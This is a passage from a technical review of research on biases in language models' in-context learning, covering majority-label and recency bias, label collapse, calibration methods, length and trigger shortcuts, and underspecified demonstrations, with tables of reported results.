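McKenzie and colleagues report that, on the original task, larger versions of GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's early models did worse than smaller ones. Google's PaLM improved with size. Meta's OPT and a fine-tuned series of GPT-3 models mostly either improved with size or got worse before recovering. GPT-4 was almost always right.

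McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models copy the common answer and larger ones copy the recent answer, which would explain a decline. An improvement is harder to interpret, because a model that switches from copying 35 to copying 39 improves as much as one that starts solving equations. GPT-4 was probably calculating, since the sums are easy, but its score on this task isn't enough to confirm that.

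### How much skew it takes

Four examples allow only a few mixes of answers. *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2023) varied the mix in steps of 10 percentage points, from no yes examples to all yes examples. It used 50 examples for BoolQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 10 for RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A third dataset, of tweets about a conspiracy theory linking COVID-19 to 5G, had three possible labels, and the paper tried 15 selected mixes of 28 examples for it.

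They measure robustness as the share of mixes on which a model's score stays within 10 percent of its best. The score is weighted F1, the average of the F1 for each answer, with more weight for answers that are more common among the queries. They ran every model with and without an instruction describing the task.

| Model | BoolQ, without → with instruction | RTE, without → with | COVID-5G, without → with |
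|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-7B | 55% → 64% | 73% → 82% | 40% → 47% |
| MPT-7B | 46% → 82% | 55% → 64% | 0% → 40% |
| OpenLlama-13B | 55% → 73% | 82% → 91% | 20% → 27% |
| MPT-30B | 64% → 82% | 91% → 100% | 20% → 47% |
| Falcon-40B | 55% → 91% | 73% → 100% | 33% → 53% |

The instruction helped every model on every dataset, mainly when the mix was extreme. This is expected, because a prompt with 50 yes answers and no instruction doesn't show when to answer no. Larger models were generally more robust, though not across families. With the instruction, MPT-7B beat the larger OpenLlama-13B on BoolQ. All the models were less robust on the COVID-5G tweets, but that dataset differed from the others in its mixes and subject as well as in the number of labels.

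Robustness here means only that the score is steady. On BoolQ, where about 62 percent of the answers are yes, a program that always answered yes would have a robustness of 100 percent and a weighted F1 of about 0.47, higher than the 0.44 that OpenLlama-7B averaged with the instruction. The large models scored well above this level (0.61 for Falcon-40B), so their robustness is more informative. The 0 percent for MPT-7B seems inconsistent with the definition, since a model's best mix is always within 10 percent of its best score.

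*Beyond Performance* has the broadest test, covering 197 tasks with two possible answers. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight examples per task and varied the share of the more frequent answer from 50 to 100 percent. Average bias and performance barely changed until the rarer answer had only one example or none. Models with *instruction tuning*, extra training on following instructions, were less sensitive to the imbalance than those without it.

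However, their method may hide moderate shifts. At each level of skew, they averaged the results of a set that favoured one answer and a set that favoured the other, and their bias measures record the size of a lean but not its direction. Suppose a model leans towards answer A by 20 points with balanced examples. If the skew moves it by 10 points, it leans towards A by 30 when A is frequent and by 10 when B is, and the average is still 20. If the skew moves it by 40 points, it leans by 60 towards A in one case and by 20 towards B in the other, and the average is 40. The measured bias would stay flat until the shift exceeded the original lean, even if the shift grew steadily.

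The models did favor some answers over others. With eight examples, the spread in accuracy between answers was still about 40 percent of overall accuracy. Average performance could stay flat despite this bias, because skewing the examples against it helps and skewing them toward it hurts, so the effects can offset each other. The result is good evidence that moderate skew does little damage on average, but weaker evidence that it leaves individual answers unchanged.

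*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) measured the direction of the shift with medical images. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a skin lesion was malignant and whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. They kept the number of examples fixed and raised the share that were positive. The models' positive predictions rose almost linearly with that share, except for two outliers on the X-rays when every example was positive. The paper omits Claude's X-ray results because the model declined to answer so many of the questions.

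Xu and colleagues then held the number of examples fixed but made the disease more common in one group of patients than another. On the skin images, the rate of positive predictions differed by up to about 30 percentage points between patients with light and dark skin. On the X-rays, the difference between men and women was closer to 10. The models could identify skin type accurately from the photographs but were much worse at identifying sex from an X-ray, which may explain why the difference was smaller on the X-rays. The simple formula with one constant b(C) does not fit this result, because the examples in effect gave the models a separate prior for each group.

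### Why the findings differ

Model size and instruction tuning account for part of the difference. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European multilingual models, varies both in a test that again uses film reviews, with every unbalanced mix of labels across four examples. It measures the link between the majority label and the model's answer with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other.

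| Salamandra model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.01 |

If a model gives both answers equally often overall, a V of 0.33 means it outputs Positive 33 percentage points more often after mostly positive examples than after mostly negative ones. For the tuned 7-billion-weight model, the difference is about one point. Tuning mattered more than size here, since the tuned small model was less biased than the untuned large one.

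Size and tuning can't fully explain the differences, because Xu and colleagues found strong effects in commercial models far more capable than Salamandra. But the tasks in that study were much harder. Most film reviews are clearly positive or negative, so the query gives a capable model strong evidence, and a modest shift in its prior changes few answers. A photograph of a skin lesion is often ambiguous. The small values for the larger Salamandra models could therefore mean that their priors shifted less, that they extracted more evidence from the reviews, or both. A test on one easy task can't separate these explanations.

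The studies also measured different things. Gupta and colleagues counted how often the score stayed near its peak, Reif and Schwartz averaged a measure of bias that ignores direction, and Xu and colleagues tracked how often the models gave the positive answer. The last measure detects any steady drift, even one too small to affect the other two.

### A judge that learned to say yes

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, with a few graded examples in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tests what happens when most of those examples are acceptances. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi used LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The judge read answers to questions about short videos, compared each one with a reference answer, and output yes (accept) or no (reject).

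For each of two video collections, the researchers kept a set of 200 answers fixed while changing the judge's four examples. Two people graded every answer independently and agreed on about 85 percent. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the rest. In the first collection, NExT-QA, 113 of the 200 answers (56.5 percent) were accepted through this process. The published error counts give the judge's accuracy separately for these accepted answers and for the rejected ones.

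| Judge's four examples | Answers the judge accepted | Right on the 113 acceptable answers | Right on the 87 unacceptable answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 62.8% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 93.8% | 24.1% | 59.0% |

With three yes examples and one no example, the judge accepted 86.0 percent of the answers. It wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. The opposite skew did not make the judge reject more answers. With one yes example and three no examples, it accepted 58.0 percent, which was 1.5 points from the human consensus and slightly more than with either balanced set. Results were similar on the second collection, MSVD-QA. People accepted 63.5 percent of the answers there, while the judge accepted 83.0 percent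 when most examples were yes and 64.0 percent when most were no.

Such a judge could make a system look much better than it is, because developers often report the share of accepted answers as the system's accuracy. Overall agreement with people would not reveal the problem, because the judge matched the consensus on 63.5 percent of the NExT-QA answers with the yes-heavy set, which is between the 59.0 and 65.5 percent it matched with the two balanced sets.

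The figures give little support to Ahmad and colleagues' suggestion that the judge already leans towards yes, so that a yes-heavy set pushes it further while a no-heavy set must first cancel the lean. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, and on MSVD-QA its acceptance rate was 2.0 points below theirs with one balanced set and 2.5 above with the other. A cluster of answers that the judge only narrowly rejected could also produce a jump in one direction. The researchers didn't record the judge's probabilities, which would have shown whether such a cluster existed.

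The researchers also tested only one example set at each skew, and the yes-heavy set had a different mix of question types. As a check, they compared prompts with a single example. Acceptance rates were 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA with a yes example than with a no example. But this comparison used only two examples of each kind, and the NExT-QA rate varied by 18 points across all five single examples. In these runs, the examples could also change the answers that the judge was grading.

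The order of the four examples stayed the same within each set, so recency may have contributed too. The experiment is strong evidence that changing a judge's examples can inflate its verdicts by 30 points. The claim that the bias works in only one direction is based on one model with 8 billion weights and one set of mostly "no" examples, so it needs testing on more models and more sets of this kind.

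### Long records with few failures

An AI agent that learns from its own past decisions may have a skewed set of examples simply because most of its steps were correct. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models judge whether a step in a chain of reasoning was correct, using tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 earlier steps labeled with the right verdicts, and 66 to 95 percent of those steps were correct.

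Balanced accuracy averaged 59.86 percent across five tasks and four open models, compared with 50 percent for always giving the same answer. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, had an ordinary accuracy of 84.85 percent on object tracking. It accepted nearly 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only 42 of the 104 incorrect ones.

The same records contained enough information to do much better, but the language models failed to use it. In another setup, Mo and colleagues used the language models only to convert each step into numbers, then passed these to LimiX-2, a separate model trained to make predictions from tables of data. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.37 percent, and on object tracking the combined system caught 93 of the 104 incorrect steps.

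The models may have accepted too many steps because they were bad at spotting errors or inclined to approve whatever they read, rather than because of majority-label bias. Without a comparison with a balanced record, we can't tell which explanation is right.

### One answer regardless of the query

Balanced examples do not guarantee balanced answers. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied cases in which a model almost always gives the same label, whatever the query. They tested two ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and three diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several passes. The models classified film reviews and judged whether requests were safe. Guo and Yuan also replaced the usual labels with other pairs of words, so that a good review might be labelled "quiet" and a bad one "loud".

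All five models collapsed onto one label for some label pairs, even when the two labels alternated and appeared equally often. With "circle" and "square", they answered "circle" at least 80 percent of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "strong" and "weak", all five worked normally. With eight alternating examples, Llama-3-8B collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs that could be scored for it, and Qwen3.5-9B on 7 of 20. The diffusion models were not generally more or less prone to collapse than the others. One of them handled the usual "positive" and "negative" labels well, while the other four models leaned towards "positive".

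Majority-label bias can't explain a collapse when no label is in the majority. In about three quarters of the collapsed cases, the model moved towards the word it preferred when the prompt had no examples. A collapsed model would score close to 50 percent on a balanced test, as would random guessing, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the collapse.

Order still mattered for some pairs. One of the diffusion models, LLaDA-Instruct, mostly answered "cat" when eight examples alternated between "cat" and "dog", and mostly "dog" when examples with the same label were grouped. Both orders end with "dog", so a simple preference for the last answer doesn't explain the change. No order helped for "circle" and "square".

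### What calibration can correct

If the bias is a constant shift, estimating the shift is enough to remove it. Zhao and colleagues' method, *contextual calibration*, estimates it by replacing the query with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then assign Positive and Negative a probability of 50 percent each. With one pair of review examples, GPT-3 assigned Positive 61.8 percent.

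The method divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty query and picks the answer with the larger result. Suppose the model gives a new review 60 percent Positive and 40 percent Negative. The calibrated scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to Negative. With two possible answers, the method raises the cut-off for Positive from 50 to 61.8 percent. In the log-odds formula, dividing in this way subtracts an estimate of b(C).

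With eight examples in the prompt, calibration raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.0 to 82.0 percent. It did not improve the full-size model, which was already at 95.6 percent. Calibration also removes biases that don't come from the examples. With no examples in the prompt, it raised the full-size model's accuracy on the 14-topic task from 22.0 to 59.7 percent.

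Contextual calibration did much worse on later models. *Beyond Performance* found little or no improvement for Llama-2, and the method made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned versions. Reif and Schwartz suspect that "N/A" is too unlike the text these models learned to handle. They instead remove each demonstration from the prompt in turn, pose its input as a query, and record the model's probabilities. They average these over the demonstrations that share an answer, and then across answers, so that a frequent answer doesn't dominate the estimate. With 8 or 16 examples, this reduced bias more than the older methods did, though a good deal remained. It needs at least one example of every answer, so it can't correct a prompt in which all the answers are the same.

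*Batch calibration* estimates the shift as the average log-odds over a batch of queries, then subtracts it from each query's log-odds. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), the method's inventors wanted to avoid the inaccurate estimates that earlier methods gave on tasks with several sentences. Guo and Yuan compared the methods on 45 collapsed conditions with eight examples. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration restored the balance of answers in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the probabilities contained no useful information about the query once the shift was removed.

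Those queries were split evenly between the two answers, which is the ideal case for batch calibration. Suppose that 90 of 100 queries should get yes, with an average log-odds of +2, and the other 10 should get no, with an average of −2. The batch average is +1.6. Subtracting it turns every correct yes with log-odds below 1.6 into a no, even though the model was unbiased. An agent's record in which 95 percent of steps are correct would pose the same problem. All these methods also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

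### What balancing leaves

Balancing the examples requires no access to probabilities, and it removes the surplus that causes majority-label bias. Recency bias can remain, so the order should also vary. GPT-3 leaned towards Negative after two Positive and then two Negative reviews. A preference for particular label words can also remain, as in the "circle" and "square" prompts. The judge's balanced accuracy differed by almost seven points between two balanced sets, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four sets.

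Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the share of positive examples to the share they expect among the queries, overall and within each group of patients. In their skin images, 25 percent of the lesions were malignant, so a prompt with equal numbers of malignant and benign examples would have encouraged too many cancer predictions. For the video judge, people accepted 56.5 percent of the answers in one collection and 63.5 percent in the other, so equal numbers were close to the true rate. When the examples are a fair sample of the queries, a good reasoner would use the frequency of each answer as evidence.

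Even when the examples had the same rate of malignancy in both groups, GPT-4o's predictions differed between patients with light and dark skin. With no examples, it predicted malignancy about equally often for both groups. As Xu and colleagues added matched examples, its rate of malignancy predictions for patients with dark skin rose to roughly 10 percentage points above the rate for patients with light skin. Its F1 score improved for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin, whichever group the examples came from. Something in the images was affecting its predictions, which counting the labels would not have revealed.

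## When a misleading feature fits every example

Many prompts state the task in words as well as showing examples. A reader who understands a question such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" already knows the rule. If another feature of the examples also predicts every answer, a model that follows that feature has ignored the question. The error is harder to identify when the prompt has no instruction that distinguishes between the rules, because following the feature may then be reasonable.

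### Judging a bet by its result

Hindsight Neglect, the contest task in which David wins a bad bet, is a clear case. The right verdict on a bet depends on its expected value rather than its result:

expected value = P(win) × gain − P(loss) × loss.

For David's bet, this gives 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = 0.30 − 47.00 = −46.70 dollars. The table compares his bet with two of the ten demonstrations.

| Bet | Use | Expected value | Result | Right decision? |
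|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | demonstration | −$818.55 | lost | no |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of winning $250 | demonstration | +$173.50 | won | yes |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | query | −$46.70 | won | no |

In the demonstrations, the shortcut "yes if the person won" gives the same answers as the real rule. In all 315 of the task's queries, the two give opposite answers. Since the only options are yes and no, every wrong answer matches the shortcut, so the shortcut rate is 100 percent minus the accuracy.

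A right answer is less informative because a model could reach it without considering the amounts. In all three bets in the table, the more likely outcome agrees with the expected value, so checking whether a win was more likely than a loss would be enough. A bet with a 60 percent chance of losing 5 dollars and a 40 percent chance of winning 250 dollars would test for this shortcut, because a loss is more likely but the expected value is +97 dollars. If the person lost, judging by either the actual outcome or the more likely one would give no, while the rule would give yes.

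### Worse with size, then better

McKenzie and colleagues tested models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The smallest models scored close to 50 percent, and accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² operations. Accuracy declined strongly in the DeepMind and Anthropic models, while OPT and the fine-tuned GPT-3 series showed some signs of recovery at larger sizes. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 percent with GPT-4.

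The recovery is clearest in PaLM, which Wei, Kim and colleagues tested at four sizes in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The last column of the table gives the results after they added another demonstration to the prompt.

| PaLM model | Training operations | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, one demonstration added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7% | 53.0% |
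| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3% | 84.1% |

An accuracy of 20 percent means the 8-billion-weight model gave the shortcut's answer four times in five. It had learned something the smallest model had not, but it was the wrong thing. Wei and colleagues suggest that Hindsight Neglect contains an easier "distractor task", understanding how the bet turned out. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can ignore the distractor and weigh the odds.

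A little algebra shows how this produces a dip. Suppose a model follows the rule on a share q of the queries, follows the shortcut on a share s, and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = q + (1 − q − s)/2 = 1/2 + (q − s)/2.

Accuracy falls below one half whenever the model follows the shortcut more often than the rule. Because accuracy depends only on the difference between those two rates, it can't show how high either one is. The 62-billion-weight model could have scored 44.8 percent by guessing on nearly every query, or by following the rule on about 45 percent of queries and the shortcut on the other 55 percent.

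Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it. The medium-sized models might have judged bets by their results even without the ten demonstrations, since people often talk about decisions this way. Replacing a few of the demonstrations with bets that were wise but lost, or foolish but won, would show how much of the error came from them.

The added demonstration comes close to such a test, but it contained eleven bets rather than one. It repeated the task's full format, with ten bets whose results matched their expected values, then an eleventh whose result did not, along with the correct answer. The new prompt had 21 solved bets, one of which contradicted the shortcut. The 62-billion-weight model improved by 17.7 percentage points, so it could apparently use the counterexample. The 8-billion-weight model hardly changed, and its accuracy was only 14.0 percent when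 the researchers used the same added block for every query instead of a random one.

More examples didn't remove the problem in Anthropic's early models either. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect improved at each model size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. These results are from 2022 and 2023. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the contest's tasks and found little decline as the models reasoned for longer.

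### Long texts and short texts

A misleading feature can be as simple as the length of a text. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested whether models would pick up a link between a text's length and its label. They used seven datasets, each with two possible answers, and every prompt stated the question in plain words, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

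The researchers built a skewed set of 16 demonstrations from the eight longest texts with one answer and the eight shortest with the other. They also tried the reverse pairing and, for comparison, random selections. In PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, the examples averaged about 28 words for one answer and about 84 for the other, including the question. A length cut-off would therefore have sorted all the demonstrations correctly.

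Schoch and Ji then divided the test questions into six groups by length and measured accuracy separately for each answer. If the "true" examples were short, a model that had picked up the link between length and answer should recognise short true cases more often than long ones. The five models they tested, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, were less accurate on cases whose length did not match that of the examples with the same answer. Reversing the pairing matters because long texts may be harder to judge whatever the examples look like.

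The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew stronger as the number rose to 32. A growing difference in length does not explain this increase, since in PAWS the difference shrank slightly because a larger selection has to include less extreme texts. With 16 demonstrations, a wider difference strengthened the bias, but the bias still appeared in one dataset when the average lengths differed by only two or three words. The two classes probably overlapped in length in that case, so models can pick up a feature that predicts the answers imperfectly.

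Schoch and Ji compared four OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, and the larger ones were more biased on some datasets but not on others. They expect the bias to appear in even larger models but did not test any.

They also tried to remove a length bias with demonstrations. They first created the bias by fine-tuning models on 200 examples in which length predicted the answer, then gave the models 16 demonstrations with the opposite skew. These demonstrations reversed the bias, so a model that had linked short texts with "true" now linked long texts with it. Randomly chosen demonstrations largely cancelled the bias, but this works only if they come from a balanced collection.

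### Planted words and sentences

Every text has a length, but experimenters can also insert a misleading feature. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) inserted triggers, which are words, symbols or sentences irrelevant to the answer. In a typical test, they gave a model four labelled reviews and added "This is a shortcut." to the end of every review with one particular label. They then added the same sentence to test reviews with the other label, so each of these was a diagnostic query.

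With a common word as the trigger in both the demonstrations and the test reviews, the accuracy of GPT2-large on one set of film reviews fell from 63.46 to 22.01 percent, far below chance. The researchers checked that the triggers weren't just making the text harder to read. Putting them only in the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and putting them only in the test reviews changed it by less than 4.

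Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, and the 2024 survey by Song and colleagues presented this as a finding of several studies. The trend is less consistent across the four OPT models when their published drops are averaged over the four datasets.

| OPT model | Average drop, planted word | Average drop, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
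| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Only the largest model stands out with the planted word, and size made little difference with the planted sentence. In another task, finding a film director's name in a sentence, the drop from a planted word shrank from 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model to 6.6 in the largest. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is also weak evidence, because the smaller one was at chance on the original reviews and had learned too little for a trigger to disrupt.

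In one test with eight demonstrations, the trigger lowered accuracy more when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in four. Adding demonstrations generally weakened the trigger's effect but strengthened the length bias. This may be because a planted sentence is conspicuous after one example, while a tendency in length becomes visible only over several.

No ordinary set of reviews would contain the sentence "This is a shortcut," so the researchers also rewrote the examples of one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. Accuracy again fell noticeably on test texts that paired the style with the other label. The researchers consider style a more realistic shortcut, since reviews from one source may well share both a style and an opinion.

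### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the content of the demonstrations instead of adding a marker to them. In their sentiment test, they edited a sentence to reverse its meaning and updated the label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). Both versions are correct examples of the same task, and every example came with an explicit instruction to judge sentiment.

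They used 32 demonstrations, edited between none and all of them, and repeated each condition with 100 random selections. The queries were unedited sentences.

| Model | No demonstrations | None edited | Half edited | 75% edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% |
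| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

With all 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B did far worse than with no examples. The largest models from the recent Gemma and Qwen families lost less than one point. Larger models in the same family didn't always do better. Llama-2-13B kept an accuracy of 97.3 percent, while Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6 percent.

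The shape of the decline is consistent with models learning a shortcut. In the edited example above, the label is the opposite of what the word "wonderful" suggests. If every demonstration works this way, a model can get them all right by reversing the sentiment of the wording. Leaving a quarter of the demonstrations unedited is enough to contradict that rule, and most models' performance fell little until every demonstration was edited. Qiu and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may come to treat reversal as part of the task.

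To check whether the models had merely lost track of the task, the researchers replaced examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east". With all the examples replaced, Llama-2-7B scored 85.6 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1 percent, much better than with the edited reviews. General disruption could therefore explain some of the drop in Llama-2-7B's score, but not most of it.

Qiu and colleagues separate the correctness of a demonstration from its usefulness, which they define as

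usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it.

If removing an example lowers the error rate from 14 to 10 percent, the example's usefulness is −4 points, even if its label is correct. Usefulness also depends on the queries. On edited queries, replacing all the unedited demonstrations with edited ones raised accuracy in 11 of 15 models. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 88.7 percent.

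Edited examples may also have more or less influence than their number suggests. Suppose 24 of 32 examples are edited, and the last eight positions count double. If the edited examples come last, they have 32 of the 40 units of weight, or 80 percent. If they come first, they have 24, or 60 percent. Llama-2-7B's results roughly fit this pattern. With 28 edited examples, it scored 58.1 percent when they came last and 72.9 percent when their positions were random. But Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited examples came first, so the pattern of weights differs between models. Qiu and colleagues offer the weights as a way to think about the effect and did not measure them directly.

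They also tested logic and mathematics problems, adding clutter to the demonstrations without changing their answers. In the logic problems, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises. When all eight demonstrations were edited, the effect depended on difficulty.

| Model | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% → 80.1% | 72.9% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 51.9% |
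| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.4% → 95.5% | 88.3% → 85.5% | 74.5% → 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0% → 95.8% | 86.8% → 85.4% | 75.2% → 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.0% → 97.6% | 92.1% → 91.7% | 87.1% → 86.6% |

The mathematics problems contained added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. These tests used 16 demonstrations and only the Llama-2 models. On the complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the two larger models did not get worse. On the simple problems, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models each lost several points, but the middle-sized model did not.

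These two tests are weaker evidence of shortcut learning than the sentiment test. Irrelevant facts in the examples do not suggest a rival answer when the query contains no such facts, so there is no shortcut rate to calculate. The edited problems are also longer, which can itself lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with much longer ones retrieved from training data cut accuracy from 68.10 to 26.50 percent. Using fewer of the longer demonstrations, so that the prompt returned to its original length, restored accuracy to about 68 percent. Removing demonstrations also removes whatever else was distracting in them, so this does not prove that length alone was responsible. Still, a test of misleading content should keep the length equal.

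### Are these tests too artificial?

One objection is that someone designed all these examples to mislead. Hindsight Neglect requires ten bets in a row to turn out as the odds suggest, the length experiments use the most extreme texts in a dataset, and the triggers are artificial. McKenzie and colleagues partly accept this criticism. One reason they awarded no first or second prizes in their contest was that many entries did not sufficiently demonstrate real consequences.

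But the pattern in Hindsight Neglect could easily arise by accident. If each of ten bets has a 90 percent chance of a result that matches the sign of its expected value, all ten will match with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Someone who wrote down ten such real bets, with the right verdict on each, would produce a perfectly misleading prompt about one time in three. If the chance for each bet were only 70 percent, the probability would be under 3 percent.

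A similar calculation applies to any small set of examples. Suppose a prompt has k yes/no demonstrations, and an irrelevant feature is present in each with a probability of one half. The feature will match the answers perfectly, or be their exact opposite, with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. For six demonstrations, that is 1 in 32. A text has many features, though, and if 20 of them vary independently, the chance that at least one predicts every answer is

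1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47 percent.

With 16 demonstrations, the chance falls to about 0.06 percent. A longer prompt therefore protects well against coincidence, but not against a correlation in the collection the examples come from, because a larger sample reproduces that correlation more faithfully.

Such correlations are common. Schoch and Ji cite earlier findings that length helps predict the labels in two widely used inference datasets, and that choosing the longer ending beats chance in a test of story completion. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports strong correlations between surface features and labels in an existing set of logic problems, even though the task is purely formal. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), models trained on benchmarks of images, text and medical data often rely on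 such features, and can then do badly on some groups of cases while their average accuracy stays high.

This evidence is mostly about datasets and models trained on them. It shows that demonstrations drawn from such datasets can contain misleading features, but not that a model reading the prompt will use them. Queries from the same dataset would tend to share the correlation, so the shortcut would often give the right answer, and the problem would stay hidden until the model received queries where the correlation didn't hold.

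The sentiment experiment provides more direct evidence because its unedited demonstrations were also misleading. In a sentence such as "I can say that this film is wonderful", the label agrees with the emotional word, so the rule "follow the wording" fits the example. The edited sentences break that pattern. The table shows how models did on them with no demonstrations and with 32 unedited ones.

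| Model | Edited queries, no demonstrations | Edited queries, 32 unedited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3% | 99.9% |

Eleven of the 15 models did worse with these demonstrations than with none, and several fell below 50 percent. Nobody had edited the examples to mislead, but they came from a benchmark of short, human-written test sentences and may be more uniform than ordinary reviews. The largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma models improved, even though the Qwen models ran with written reasoning switched off. Size alone did not prevent a drop, since the 72-billion-parameter model in the older Qwen2.5 family fell from 89.1 to 80.2 percent.

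## Which rule the examples support when several fit

Suppose a prompt has no instruction and labels its reviews 1 and 0 instead of positive and negative. Every review labelled 1 praises a film, and every review labelled 0 complains about a restaurant. The numbers could stand for sentiment or for topic, and nothing in the prompt favours either reading, so 1 and 0 are equally defensible answers for a positive review of a restaurant. The test measures which rule the model tends to apply, and a user who had the other rule in mind can't fairly call the answer a mistake.

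### Sentiment or topic

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues built prompts like this from 16 reviews, eight for each number. They tested the model on 1,200 queries where the two features disagreed and counted how often its answer matched each feature. A share of 50 percent means the model has no overall preference.

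Of the two versions of GPT-3 tested, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 labeled 92.4 percent of the queries by sentiment. The original davinci, without that tuning, did so for only 56.1 percent, close to an even split. When the alternative was a superficial feature, such as the length of the review, words in capitals or the final punctuation mark, both versions used sentiment on 92 to 99 percent of the queries.

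The original model, davinci, did not always prefer meaning to surface features. In another test, the labels could stand for whether one sentence followed from another or for the kind of document the sentences came from, such as fiction or a government report. Davinci labeled 88.5 percent of the queries by document type, compared with 34.1 percent for text-davinci-002. But davinci may have done so because it was bad at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Testing it with the rule stated and no examples would help to check this.

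### Telling the model which rule is meant

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the other feature in four ways. They added an instruction, such as a request to predict whether the review came from a film or restaurant site. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful answer names, such as "movie" and "other". They swapped half of the 16 examples for reviews on which the two features disagreed, labelled by the intended feature. Finally, they added a one-line explanation to each example, such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark. The table gives the share of text-davinci-002's answers that still followed sentiment.

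| Intended feature | No hint | Instruction | Answer names | Half the examples swapped | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 92.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Length | 98.6% | 81.1% | 27.7% | 76.1% | 42.6% |
| Words in capitals | 98.4% | 61.7% | 87.2% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
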